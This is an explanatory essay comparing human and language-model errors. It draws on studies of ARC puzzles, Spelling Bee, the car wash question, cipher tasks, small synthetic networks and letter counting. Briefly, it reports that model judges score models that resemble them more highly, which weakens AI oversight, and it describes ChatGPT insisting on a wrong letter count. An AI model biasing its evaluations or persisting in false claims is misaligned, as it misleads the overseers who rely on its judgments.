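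A few answers counted as wrong only by convention, because the rule behind them fits every example and differs from the intended rule only on the test grid. These answers made up 1.7% of the reconstructed errors in people and 6.7% in Qwen.

### Telling the two apart

LeGris and colleagues also trained classifiers to tell from the reconstructed program whether a person or a model had made the error. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random model error as more machine-like than a random human error on the same puzzle. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The classifiers scored 0.65 to 0.69 overall. They scored higher, 0.68 to 0.77, on errors from the two model configurations that were less accurate than people. Their scores on the two that were more accurate than people, 0.57 to 0.63, were not reliably better than guessing.

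The classifiers found only small, scattered differences. Models inserted arithmetic, such as doubling a number, in 10% to 16% of their errors, compared with about 5% for people. People more often skipped a single drawing or colouring step.

People and models have trouble with largely different puzzles, and differ much less in the errors they make. Across the 400 puzzles, success rates correlated at only 0.30 to 0.34 between people and each model configuration, compared with 0.49 to 0.82 among the configurations. When both fail the same puzzle, the better models' errors are hard to tell from people's.

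Several choices in the study may make human and model errors look more alike than they otherwise would. On grids of ten or more cells, LeGris and colleagues discarded answers that were wrong in only one or two cells, because these were probably mis-clicks. This removed most slips, so the comparison covers almost only mistakes. They also left out model responses with no readable grid, including those that ran out of tokens. For GPT-OSS at high effort, such responses made up 411 of the 1,153 wrong ones.

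The method could not reconstruct about half of the remaining human errors, which may include the strangest ones. It is especially likely to miss errors that make a rule more complicated, because it cannot add lines. A successful reconstruction shows only a rule that could have produced the answer, and half of the reconstructed human errors had at least two such rules.

The comparison of error types also rests on only 56 puzzles, on which people and all four configurations each made at least one error. This makes the comparison fair because all the errors come from the same puzzles, but it excludes any puzzle that every person solved and a model failed, which is the clearest case of uneven capability. LeGris and colleagues report similar trends in simplification and partial rules across the models' full set of errors, but they scored the classifiers only on these 56 puzzles.

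### How noise lowers a correlation

A correlation of 0.34 understates the real similarity if either set of success rates is noisy. If ten people attempt a puzzle and six solve it, another ten might easily produce four successes or eight. The reliability of a measurement, R, is the correlation that one would get by making it twice. The observed correlation is then roughly

r_observed = r_true × √(R_people × R_models)

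Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, asked 70 people some reasoning questions twice, and accuracy on the two occasions correlated at 0.60. If the human figures in a comparison were only that reliable, a model that perfectly matched how difficult people truly find the questions would still correlate with those figures at only 0.77.

The ARC figures may have a different reliability, but the same value can serve as an illustration. With a human reliability of 0.60 and perfectly measured models, the highest correlation between people and models would rise from 0.34 to 0.44, still below 0.49, the lowest correlation between two model configurations. Noise could explain that whole gap only if human reliability were below about 0.48. The top of the models' range calls for caution because three of the six pairs of configurations are the same model at two effort settings,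 which would be expected to agree. A fairer benchmark would be the correlation between two random halves of the human participants.

Data from a spelling game largely avoid the problem of noise in human results. In the New York Times Spelling Bee, players make as many words as they can from seven letters, one of which is compulsory. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (Tuck and Verma, 2025) uses results from 10,000 players for each of 58 puzzles, so chance hardly affects the human success rates. The correlation between human and model difficulty was still only 0.28 to 0.42. However, the model results are noisy because each model configuration attempted each puzzle only once, so it either found a given word or missed it.

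### Evidence for shared difficulties

Studdiford and Lupyan found much closer agreement between people and models in everyday reasoning. They gave 142 people and 46 language models short scenarios with a blank and two possible completions. In one, a bowl of soup is on the table, and someone turns on the stove. The soup gets colder, but people and models often chose "warmer". Both also tended to make mistakes about a person who sits in a wagon and pushes on it. Irrelevant details changed people's accuracy, as they do for models. When a person in a scenario turned around, people were better at judging whether a distant city was still north of that person than whether a painting was.

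These human errors were mistakes more than slips, since people tended to repeat them when asked again and could even justify them. That weakens a common argument that a model doesn't really reason if changing an irrelevant detail makes it fail, because by that standard people often don't reason either.

Google's small gemma-4-12b matched people best. Its average results over 22 combinations of topic and question format correlated with people's at 0.89. This figure is not comparable with the 0.34 for ARC, because it comes from the best match out of dozens of models and because averages over many questions are less noisy than results for single items. Each question offered only two completions, so everyone who failed it gave the same wrong answer. The study therefore provides no separate evidence on whether people and models would choose the same wrong answer from many.

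Human-like errors became less common as models improved. People averaged 71%, while DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 scored 90% and 87%, and the pattern of their answers was less like people's. Some of this may be unavoidable, because a model that stops getting the soup question wrong no longer shares that error with people.

Van Noord and Voors (2026) wrote 200 Dutch test puzzles for *The Shared Word*. Each puzzle gives three clues to a single word, and solvers can answer with any word. In one puzzle, the clues are a football coach, an alcoholic drink and a profession. The answer is *advocaat*, which is the coach's surname, a drink like eggnog and the Dutch word for lawyer. Three people attempted each puzzle, and they were right 54% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.8% at its maximum reasoning effort, and the best open-weight model, Gemma 3 27B, scored 39.3%.

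| People who solved the puzzle | Number of puzzles | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of three | 43 | 21.3% | 72.5% |
| One | 47 | 33.3% | 90.4% |
| Two | 53 | 41.5% | 93.4% |
| All three | 57 | 55.8% | 95.3% |

Both models did better on puzzles that more people solved. By these figures, slightly over half of Sol's failures were on the 43 puzzles that no person solved, though it solved nearly three-quarters of those. About one in eight of its failures were on the 57 puzzles that everyone solved.

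The wrong answers were also similar. In the single run that van Noord and Voors checked by hand, most of Sol's wrong answers fit one or two of the clues, as did nearly all of the best human solver's wrong words. The big difference was that the person often gave up, leaving 47 of 79 failed puzzles blank. Sol left seven of its 28 blank, because it ran out of tokens before it settled on an answer. A much weaker model, Fietje 2 Instruct, often just repeated part of a clue, which the person never did. This fits the ARC result that errors are easier to recognise as a machine's when the model is weak.

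### Evidence for different difficulties

In the Spelling Bee, models missed words that most players found. About 91% of players found "data", but 94% of the model runs that Tuck and Verma examined missed it. For "papa", the figures were 89% and 96%. The models had surely met both words many times in training. They never broke the rule about permitted letters, so they could apply it but still failed to come up with the words. Players can consult hints about the first letters and lengths of the remaining words, which inflates their success rates, but hints probably don't explain such a large gap. The tests covered small and medium-sized models from 2025, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-mini, so the figures may not hold for current models.

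Quiz questions are harder for models when the answer is poorly documented. Sugiura, Yamada and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?*, compared models with players of a Japanese quiz app on nearly 4,000 questions. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model from 2024, was wrong on 3.4% of questions whose answer has its own Wikipedia article and 12.7% of those whose answer has no entry at all. People's error rate hardly changed, from 58.1% to 59.5%. (It is so high partly because players may buzz in before they have seen the whole question.)

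Sugiura and colleagues also conclude that questions with numerical answers, such as how many of the 50 American states have a coastline, are harder for models than for people. The evidence is weak for GPT-4o, which did 2.8 points worse on these questions than on the whole set, compared with 1.9 points worse for people. It is stronger for the Japanese model Sarashina2, which did 8.1 points worse. Despite such differences, human and model error rates were positively correlated across all the questions.

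*Autoscoring Anticlimax* (Hardy, 2026) combined 890 published results on how well language models mark schoolchildren's short answers, and found that the items on which human markers agreed most were no easier for the models. This evidence is weaker than it appears, because all 890 results concern the same ten test items. The estimated relation between human and model difficulty is zero, but its 95% interval runs from −0.27 to 0.28, wide enough to include a moderate relation in either direction. Disagreement between markers may also reflect a vague marking scheme more than a difficult task.

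People with aphasia, a loss of language that often follows a stroke, offer a different kind of comparison because researchers understand fairly well how their errors arise. *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients* (Yang, Newman-Norlund et al., 2026) compared 88 patients with LLaVA 1.6, a model that takes images and text, on naming 175 pictures. The intact model's difficulties barely correlated with the patients' (0.13), but the correlation rose to about 0.50 after the researchers damaged the model by adding random noise to its weights.

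Yang and colleagues sorted the errors into types and compared how often patients and the damaged model made each type on each picture. The rates correlated for errors of meaning, such as "dog" for "cat", but not for similar-sounding words, such as "mat" for "cat", or for invented words that sound nothing like the target. They had predicted this because a person assembles a word from its sounds and the model has no such stage. Leaving aside failures to respond, the patients' most frequent type of error never matched the model's, even on pictures that were hard for both. Patients and model tended to fail on the same items but give different wrong answers. The model was deliberately damaged, so this result is weak evidence about how ordinary models fail.

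### Whether the errors arise in the same way

Two studies explain the similarities between human and model errors differently. LeGris and colleagues attribute them to limited search: people and models both settle for a simple rule when a better one would take too much work to find. Their best evidence is that GPT-OSS simplified less at higher reasoning effort, although its weights stayed the same. Studdiford and Lupyan attribute the similarities to pattern matching, in which a whole familiar situation calls up a response. They identified parts of the models that respond to specific content and others that respond to a problem's abstract structure, then disturbed each in turn. The content-sensitive parts were mainly responsible for the models' resemblance to people.

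The two explanations are compatible, since a solver could start with a familiar pattern and search further only if it has the resources. But the experiments on internal mechanisms were done only on models, and nobody can disturb selected neurons in a human participant in this way. The conclusion that people also match patterns is therefore based on the similarity between their answers and the models' answers.

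The difference in process between people and models is clearer when they mark someone else's work. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, spoiled the reasoning in correct solutions to mathematics problems but left the final answers valid. For example, they shuffled the steps or replaced the argument with one that assumed its own conclusion. The 195 human participants solved 80.8% of the original problems and recognised 74.5% of the spoiled solutions as flawed. All nine models solved at least 94.7% of the problems, but GPT-5 recognised only 51.6% of the spoiled solutions. Claude Fable 5, the best model at this task, recognised 83.4%.

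In one case, a student's solution to a problem about cars and trucks consisted of invented principles and an unsupported claim that the answer was 20. GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks and credited the student with an equation the student never wrote. Sun and colleagues argue that models often work out the answer themselves and then look for it in the solution. To test this in smaller open-weight models, they replaced the internal activity produced by the correct final answer with activity from a wrong answer. Many verdicts changed, although the written reasoning was the same.

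The size of the difference is less certain than its direction because people received only grade-school problems, while the models also received harder ones, on which the models did worse. People's accuracy was also close to chance when the flaw was a missing step, so they are not immune to the same bias. But people spent less time marking solutions than solving problems, while the models produced more text when marking flawed solutions than when solving problems.

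### Errors that models share with each other

Models resemble each other more closely than they resemble people. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had chosen at random among the three wrong options of a four-option question, they would have agreed a third of the time. Models from the same company had more errors in common, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

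Goel and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight*. They extended error consistency to account for which wrong answer each model tends to give, and found that errors became more alike as models became more capable. They also found that a model acting as a judge gives higher scores to models that resemble it.

Shared errors reduce the value of a second opinion. Take two models that each get 90 out of 100 questions right, with the error consistency of 0.22 from the earlier example. They share three failures, so the second model gets seven of the first one's ten failures right, where independent errors would have made it nine. A user who can't recognise the right answer has only disagreement as a warning. If the models give the same wrong answer in 60% of their shared failures, about 1.8 errors in 100 questions pass without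 a warning, compared with 0.3 if both the failures and the wrong answers were independent. (These numbers combine an invented kappa with the 60% from Kim and colleagues, so they only illustrate the size of the effect.)

People share misconceptions too, as the soup question shows, so a human reviewer isn't fully independent either. But the weak correlation between human and model difficulty on ARC suggests that a person will often succeed where a model fails. For the same reason, a model may catch errors that a second person would miss.

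### Which errors look alien

Model errors look most human on tasks that people also find hard. A strong model that fails such a task tends to give an answer that fits part of the evidence, such as a rule that works for two of three examples or a word that suits two of the clues. In everyday reasoning, both models and people choose the familiar outcome when a small detail has made it wrong. A reader who saw only such an answer could rarely tell whether a person or a model had given it.

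Model errors look alien mainly because they occur on easy tasks or on problems the model can solve. Examples include missing "data" when it is one of the easiest words in the puzzle, and giving full marks to empty jargon after easily solving the same problem. Some wrong answers are also odd in themselves, such as a clue repeated as its solution, but in these studies such answers come mostly from weaker models.

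These comparisons don't show whether models' slips resemble people's. LeGris and colleagues filtered out most slips, and the other studies count wrong answers without separating mistakes in carrying out a plan from mistakes in the plan itself. To find out, researchers would need to give people and models tasks that nearly everyone can do and have them attempt each one several times.

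## How learning from text leaves gaps

A language model is trained to predict text well on average, so it can still fail on cases that are easy but uncommon. For each token, the training software computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The penalty is near zero for a confident right prediction and large for a confident wrong one. Since training lowers the average penalty over the whole text, a rule that matters in one sentence out of a million hardly affects that average, however obvious the rule is to people.

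Suppose a shortcut makes the same prediction as the true rule in 999 cases out of 1,000. In the remaining case, a network that follows the rule gives the right token a probability of 99%, and one that follows the shortcut gives it 1%. The shortcut adds 4.6 to the penalty in that case, but only 0.0046 per case on average. If the network can reduce the penalty more by improving elsewhere, the shortcut may well survive. Researchers call this shortcut learning. Networks also learn general rules, especially when no shortcut predicts well enough. A person who knows the rule, however, would usually apply it to the exception too.

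### Ciphers and likely sentences

The best-known evidence that this affects full-sized language models is now three years old. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy, Yao and colleagues reasoned that a system trained to predict text should do better when the task is common in text and when the right answer is a likely piece of text. They predicted this even for tasks where likelihood shouldn't matter, then tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

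A shift cipher moves every letter of a message a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Decoding means moving the letters back, and the method is the same for all 25 possible shifts. Three shifts are much more common online than the rest. People use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers on forums, Julius Caesar used 3, and 1 is the simplest example. In one test, GPT-4 decoded 82% of messages with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3 and about half with a shift of 13. It decoded 2% with a shift of 2 and less than 3% with any of the other shifts.

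The messages in that test were ordinary sentences from a news site. McCoy and colleagues also made less likely versions by swapping in words that didn't fit the context, and then by shuffling the words. With a shift of 13, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 51% on the ordinary sentences to 13% on the shuffled ones. Its wrong answers were often fluent sentences. For one message with a shift of 12, the correct answer was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning", but GPT-4 answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

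Bayes' rule explains why the likelihood of the answer can matter:

P(answer | message) ∝ P(message | answer) × P(answer)

The first factor on the right is how well a candidate answer fits the coded message, and the second is how common the answer is as text. For a solver that applies the cipher exactly, the first factor is zero for every sentence except the right one, so the second has no influence. A solver that knows the cipher only roughly gives some weight to wrong sentences too. Suppose a strange but correct sentence fits the message 100 times better than a familiar wrong one, and the familiar one is 1,000 times more common. The wrong answer then wins by ten to one. (The numbers are invented. McCoy and colleagues don't claim that a network calculates the two factors separately, only that it should behave somewhat as if it did.)

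Comparing sorting tasks helps rule out the explanation that the rare tasks are simply harder. GPT-4 sorted words correctly into alphabetical order 80% of the time and into reverse alphabetical order 32% of the time. In a large sample of web text, mentions of alphabetical order were about 150 times as common as mentions of reverse alphabetical order. For numbers, ascending and descending order are about equally common, and GPT-4 scored 82% and 80% on them, so reversing an order was not difficult in itself.

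Frequency explains only part of the pattern. A shift of 13 was by far the most common in the web sample, yet GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3. McCoy and colleagues also asked for answers without step-by-step working, because they wanted to compare tasks rather than find the best possible score. They did not test people, so it is an assumption, though a fairly safe one, that someone who can decode one shift can decode the others.

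### What reasoning models changed

In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), the same group repeated some of the tests on o1, an OpenAI model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before it answers. o1 was almost as accurate on rare tasks as on common ones. GPT-4 had formed acronyms correctly 76% of the time from the first letters of words and 3% from the second letters, while o1 scored 100% and 99.9%. But o1 still decoded only 47% of shift-cipher messages when the answer was least likely, compared with 92% when it was most likely.

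o1 improved on rare tasks partly because the tests were too easy for it. When every word in a list began with *i*, so that o1 had to compare later letters to sort them, it again did better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order. It also used far more reasoning tokens to form acronyms from the second letters of words than from the first letters, although its accuracy was almost the same. The extra computation seems to have made up for a remaining weakness.

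McCoy and colleagues suggest two ways likelihood could still affect a model that reasons. Each reasoning step is generated text, so it can drift towards common phrases. A model that compares several lines of reasoning may also select the one that leads to a more familiar answer. They had no access to o1's reasoning, so they could not tell which of these happened.

Later work on ciphers is consistent with this. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) describes a method for generating better instructions for a task. Its instructions helped most with the uncommon shifts, possibly because they explained what to do when a shift runs past the end of the alphabet. They also helped weaker reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3-mini at low effort. Those models are old too, and a current agent could avoid the problem by writing a few lines of code to decode the message, as McCoy and colleagues had proposed for o1.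 The cipher scores are therefore out of date, but the idea of using the training text to predict where a model will fail is still useful.

### Walking to the car wash

In February 2026 a Mastodon user asked whether he should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away if he wanted to wash his car. According to Jo's *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), he put the question to Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral, and all four told him to walk. He should drive, because the car has to be at the car wash.

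The software company Opper then asked 53 models to choose between "walk" and "drive" and give a reason. As Wunderlich reports in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, 42 chose "walk" on a single run. Over ten runs, five models chose "drive" every time, 15 did so sometimes, and 33 never did. Gemini 2.5 Pro was wrong in six runs and right in four, where its stated reason was that the car needed to be there. Two of Perplexity's models chose "drive" on the single run but gave the bizarre reason that walking burns calories, and producing the food to replace them pollutes more than a short drive.

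Opper also had 10,000 people answer through an online feedback service, and 71.5% said "drive". Wunderlich compares this with GPT-5, which was right seven times out of ten. The percentages are close, but the first is the share of people who were right when each answered once, and the second is how often a single model was right over repeated attempts.

The usual explanation is that models take a shortcut. Walking is nearly always good advice when a destination is close, and the training text must contain many examples of that advice. Tang's *BrainBench* (2026), a test made of similar brainteasers, argues that models know a car must be present to be washed but fail to use that knowledge here. Some evidence supports this. In Opper's *AI Roundtable Debate*, six models had to describe the complete process from setting out to washing the car, and all six settled on driving, including Sonar Pro,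 which had first voted to walk. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly in 100 out of 100 trials when the prompt consisted of a template for structured reasoning, but in at most 30% of trials when the same template was inside a longer prompt from a commercial product.

### Distance against purpose

To find out what drives the answer, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, measured the probabilities of "walk" and "drive" directly in seven models with downloadable weights. The models wrote no reasoning first, so the experiment captures something like a first reaction. The score is

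s = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

A positive score means the model prefers walking. With the car wash 100 metres away, Qwen3.5-27B scored 2.2, or odds of about nine to one for walking, and the small Qwen3-4B scored 13.8, or about a million to one. Six of the seven models preferred walking in all six phrasings of the question. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, preferred driving in all six.

Li and colleagues then changed the goal from washing the car to buying a coffee and, separately, the distance from 100 metres to 100 kilometres. A sound reasoner should answer "walk" when the goal is coffee and still answer "drive" when the car wash is farther away. In the six models that preferred walking, changing the distance moved the score 8.7 to 38 times as much as changing the goal.

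That range is less informative than it looks, because multiplying a distance by a thousand is a drastic change. When Li and colleagues used vaguer wording instead ("take care of something" for the goal and "not far from my home" for the distance), the range fell to between 1.2 and 19. Distance still had more influence than the goal in all six models, but the ratio depends heavily on the replacement. Li and colleagues treat the ratio as a qualitative ranking.

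A second, more convincing experiment varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres in the car-wash question and in a similar question about going out for coffee. The answer should depend on the distance for coffee but always be "drive" for the car wash. The table gives the shortest tested distance at which each model preferred driving.

| Model | Car wash | Coffee shop |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 1 km | 10 km |
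| Qwen3-8B | 200 m | 1 km |
| Qwen3-14B | 500 m | 3 km |
| Qwen3-32B | 2 km | 5 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1 km | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3 km | never |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10 m | 500 m |

In all seven models, the preference for walking weakened with distance in much the same way for both questions, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.97 between the two curves. The goal had some effect, since every model switched to driving at a shorter distance for the car wash. But the goal should have made distance irrelevant, and it only changed the distance at which the models switched.

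This is true even of GPT-OSS-120B, which got the question right. Its score for the car wash also changed with distance, but happened to favor the correct answer from the start. In Opper's test, where it had to give a reason, it gave the correct answer, "drive", in only one run out of ten.

### Whether current models still fail

Most models chose walking in two of Opper's later polls, by 36 of 49 votes in a poll of 50 models and by 22 to 12 in a poll of 35. These polls include many small and older models, so the totals are weak evidence about the best ones. Claude Opus 4.8 answered "drive" in Opper's *AI Roundtable Poll* and explained that the distance was irrelevant, but that is a single answer. There seem to be no published results for the flagship models of autumn 2026.

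A correct answer would also be weaker evidence of ability now than it was in February. The question and its solution have spread widely, so both are probably in the training data of models trained since then. In one of Opper's polls, Sonar Pro supported its choice of driving by describing the "AI car wash test" and why models fail it. The case was once rare in training text but is now common, and shortcut learning implies that a model could now get it right without being any better at similar questions.

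Unfamiliar questions are a better test. Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of everyday questions and tested ten models on them, using versions available in July 2026. One question in each pair has an unstated requirement, and the other changes a few words to remove that requirement. They kept a pair only if at least four out of five human raters agreed on the best answer to each question.

When something had to be present at the destination, such as the car at a car wash, the models' answers met the requirement 73% of the time on average. GPT-5.4's answers did so only 47% of the time. When the question was whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models gave the correct answer, "drive", 46% of the time on average. For other kinds of requirement, such as that the method can do the job, their answers met it at least 92% of the time. Two of the ten models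 were close to perfect on every kind of requirement.

The models also made the opposite error. In the second version of each question, which removed the requirement, they still acted as if it applied in 19% to 28% of cases, depending on the kind of requirement. Habitually picking the more demanding option would be a shortcut too. A model that did so would do well on a list of car-wash puzzles without understanding any of them, unless the test also included the second version of each question.

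### The objection that it is a trick question

Someone who asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash implies that both are possible. The car has to be there to be washed, so a charitable listener might suppose that it is already there or that someone else is bringing it. One answer in Opper's polls mentions the second possibility. In either case, walking 50 metres is sensible advice.

The human results lend this objection some support. More than a quarter of the people in Opper's sample said "walk", although some may have answered too quickly. Li and colleagues also had to drop a version of the car-wash question because it failed validation by human raters even after a rewrite. It may have failed for another reason, such as unnatural wording, but the result gives some reason to doubt that the question has one obvious answer.

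The distance experiment cannot settle the matter, because a model that assumed the car was already there should still base its answer on distance, as it would for a trip to a coffee shop.

The models' explanations, if they can be trusted, are evidence against the charitable reading. They are mostly about fuel, exercise and convenience, and rarely about where the car is. Claude Opus 4.5 advised walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 noted that driving might make sense if the car needed an automatic wash, but still chose walking. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) quotes a reply in which the model called the question trickier than it sounds, recommended walking, and gave difficulty walking as the only reason to drive.

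The paired questions are the best evidence against the objection, because people agreed on the right choice in both versions and the models still did worst when something had to be present. Ambiguity may explain some of the wrong answers to the original question, but it doesn't explain the wider weakness.

### A network that learns only what its task needs

Nobody can say exactly what text a commercial model was trained on or which intermediate results a task requires. Small artificial tasks avoid both problems. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* uses one with two layers, in which predicting the upper layer depends on a sum from the lower layer.

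The network receives a series of boards. Each board has five slots, and four records each add a weight to one of them. The lower layer of the task is to add up the weights in each slot. The upper layer uses only the first slot. If that slot's total is 12 or less, the board counts as low and switches a hidden mode off. If the total is 24 or more, the board counts as high and switches the mode on. Any total in between is neutral and leaves the mode unchanged. When the mode is off, the next board has a 50% chance of being low and a 25% chance of being high. When the mode is on, these chances are reversed.

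The preprint's author trained small networks, of about 40,000 weights, only to predict the category of the next board. He then fitted a simple classifier, called a probe, to recover each slot's total from the networks' internal activity. The probe's accuracy for the first slot rose from 26–37% before training to 97–98% afterwards, while its accuracy for the other four fell from 24–37% to 5–10%. A more flexible probe still recovered those four totals 38% of the time, so the information was still present but harder to extract. When the author changed the task to require all five totals, the probe could recover all five.

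The networks' average error was less than a thirtieth of the study's limit, but they failed badly on some constructed sequences in which a high or low board was followed by up to eight neutral ones. The worst errors there were 0.25 to 0.26, and completely confusing the two modes would give 0.25, so the networks had in effect lost track of the mode. Such sequences are rare in training because the probability of eight neutral boards in a row is about 1 in 65,000. Errors were smaller in a later round of training that included these sequences, but none of that round's nine networks trained on prediction alone met all of the study's criteria. Two of the three networks that also received the exact totals as input met them all.

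The networks also misread some boards. In three networks from that later round, 433 of 473 misreadings were on boards whose first total was within one unit of a threshold, though such boards make up less than 4% of all possible boards. Adding more of them to the training data did not reliably fix the errors, so a lack of examples can't be the whole cause.

In a further experiment, the author took a network that already calculated the totals perfectly and trained it on the prediction task alone. After a single training step, it got only 5 to 518 of 1,555 test cases exactly right, depending on the run. When the author blocked the prediction task from changing the part of the network that calculated the totals, all 1,555 stayed correct. A network can therefore lose an exact skill when training rewards only a result that depends on that skill.

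### A solver that fails on solved puzzles

Bhatia generated a million random starting boards for the 15 puzzle, had a conventional algorithm solve each one, and trained a small network of the type behind ChatGPT to continue the written solutions. He then tested it on 3,000 new boards. It reproduced the algorithm's exact moves on 2,996, solved two more by another route, and failed to solve the other two. The puzzle has more than ten trillion arrangements, so the network can't have memorised the answers.

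Bhatia then gave the network a board one move from solved. It made a few wrong moves and tried to slide a tile that could not move. It did no better with a board that was already solved, where it only had to produce the full stop. It had given its first wrong moves a probability of over 97%, so its confidence did not help identify the errors. Bhatia always took the most likely token, so a rerun would repeat the mistake.

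The cause is the choice of training boards. Random boards are nearly always well scrambled, and only about one in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a set of a million boards probably contained none. The puzzles that are easiest for a person were therefore the most unusual for the network.

The network had trained on the last move many times, because every solution in its training data passes through a board one move from the end. But that board always came after a long series of earlier moves. The network had almost certainly never met it as a starting position, written out in the first 16 tokens. A person would see the same board in both cases, but the network had only learned to continue sequences that included the earlier moves.

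### How far the small cases carry over

Both experiments show that a network can have near-perfect average accuracy and still fail completely on inputs that look easy, even when the task follows a fixed rule and the network has solved thousands of harder cases. They also trace at least some of the failures to the training. They can't show how often a large model fails this way, or prove that any particular blunder by GPT-6 Astra has the same cause. The two-layer study states the same limits and leaves larger systems as "a test to run".

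Large models differ from these networks in several ways that should help them. They have far more weights, and their training text includes easy cases as well as hard ones, since simple sums and children's puzzles are plentiful online. They also go through further training and can write out their reasoning, which in o1 nearly removed the difference in performance between common and rare tasks. Adding some easy boards to the training data would probably close Bhatia's gap.

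But ordinary text has gaps too, because people seldom write down what every reader already knows. Advice to walk short distances is common, but writers have little reason to explain that a car must be present to be washed. That fact may therefore be as rare in text as the nearly solved board was in Bhatia's data. The parallel is plausible, though none of these studies measured how often such facts appear.

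The cipher and sorting tests are the best reason to think that the mechanism also operates at full scale, because McCoy and colleagues used the frequency of tasks in text to predict which ones GPT-4 would do poorly on, and were mostly right. The evidence for current models is weaker. The July tests by Li and colleagues fit a learned shortcut, but they measured only the answers, which could also have other causes. Rarity also can't explain every gap, since models in the Spelling Bee missed words as common as "data".

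## What the model receives as input

A tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, normally turns a common word like "data" into a single token, so a language model receives one number for all four letters. People see the letters whenever they read the word. Some elementary tasks are easy for people because they can just look at the text, while the model's input lacks the necessary information or contains it in a form that is hard to use.

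### Letters inside tokens

Most language models get their tokens from byte-pair encoding. The software starts with single characters, finds the most common adjacent pair in a large sample of text, and merges it into a new unit. After many thousands of merges, common words are single tokens and rarer ones consist of several pieces. A limited vocabulary can then cover any text. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) points out that no list of whole words could do this, because new terms keep appearing. Longer tokens also save computation, since the network runs once for every token it writes.

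GPT-4o's tokenizer splits "strawberry" into "st", "raw" and "berry", according to *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (2024). Suppose these tokens have the invented numbers 501, 7,220 and 18,034. To count the r's, the model must have learned that token 7,220 contains one r and token 18,034 contains two. It can't work this out from the numbers. But a token always has the same spelling, so a model can learn its letters from training text such as spelling lessons and alphabetical lists.

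Models do learn a good deal of spelling. Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, trained probes on the internal activity of 16 open-weight models with up to 14 billion weights. They placed each word in a sentence that contained no question about it. In every model, the probes identified the word's first letter, last letter and most frequent letter more accurately than guesses based on its length or an unordered list of its letters. About 70% of this advantage was already present in the tokens' vectors before the network processed them.

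By contrast, the probes could hardly recover a word's length from the model's representation of the word itself, but they could recover it from the representation just before the model answered a question about length. Some facts about spelling therefore come with the token, and the network has to assemble others when a question requires them. Larger models had more of the information that appeared only after a question, but not reliably more of the stored information.

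Spelling a word out first makes its letters easier to count. If a model writes "s-t-r-a-w-b-e-r-r-y", most tokenizers give each letter its own token, and these tokens become part of the input for the next step. The model can then recall the letters one at a time and count tokens already in its input, instead of recalling and counting them all at once. *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization* (2024) separates the letters in the question itself. The choice of separator matters because a tokenizer often merges a letter with the comma or space next to it.

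### How much of the difficulty is tokenization

In *SyntaxBench*, Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026) asked eight open-weight models how many characters a string contains. Without reasoning, accuracy fell from 97.7% on single-token English words to 46.2% on words of six tokens or more. With reasoning, it fell from 100% to 75%. Tokenization may explain these drops, but word length may also contribute, because words with more tokens are longer, and their characters are harder to count for other reasons.

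A better test compares English words with random strings of the same lengths. Tokenizers pack about 3.2 characters of English into a token, but only 1.9 characters of a random string, so less of the random string's spelling is hidden. Larni and colleagues compared the two kinds of text 197 times across all their tasks. Only 25 comparisons showed a clear difference, and the random strings were easier in 23. If familiarity explained the difference, the English words should have been easier.

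Counting itself is also difficult for models. *CharBench* (2025) found that accuracy at counting a letter in a word depended strongly on how many times the letter occurred, and less on how the tokenizer had split the word.

Landymore (2026), in *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted*, describes a similar case from a September 2026 video, in which a user asked ChatGPT's voice mode how many e's are in "seventeen". ChatGPT spelled the word correctly, letter by letter, but insisted that there were three e's instead of four. Once the letters were in the conversation, the word's original token could not fully explain the error.

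### Whether current models can count letters

The strawberry question became famous in 2024, when GPT-4o was OpenAI's main model. *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (2025) had GPT-4o count the r's in 7,790 words and found a significant failure rate. Dataconomy reported in December 2025 that GPT-5.2 in ChatGPT still counted two r's in "strawberry", while Claude, Gemini and several other chatbots counted three.

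OpenAI announced in April 2026 that ChatGPT could now count the r's in "strawberry". TechRadar's *ChatGPT just announced it can finally pass* (2026) tested GPT-5.5, which correctly counted three r's in "strawberry" but only two in "cranberry", which also has three. This was one reporter's single attempt, but it suggests that the original question is no longer a good test. In a poll by Opper, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and two other models all answered correctly for "strawberry". Claude Fable 5 spelled the word out and added that the question was famous for catching AI models.

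Results on less famous questions show that the ability to count characters has itself improved. When Larni and colleagues put four worked examples in the prompt, the version of Qwen3.5 with 2 billion weights gave the right number of characters 69.8% of the time, and the version with 27 billion did so 95.8% of the time. Flagship models are much larger and normally reason before they answer, so they probably do at least as well.

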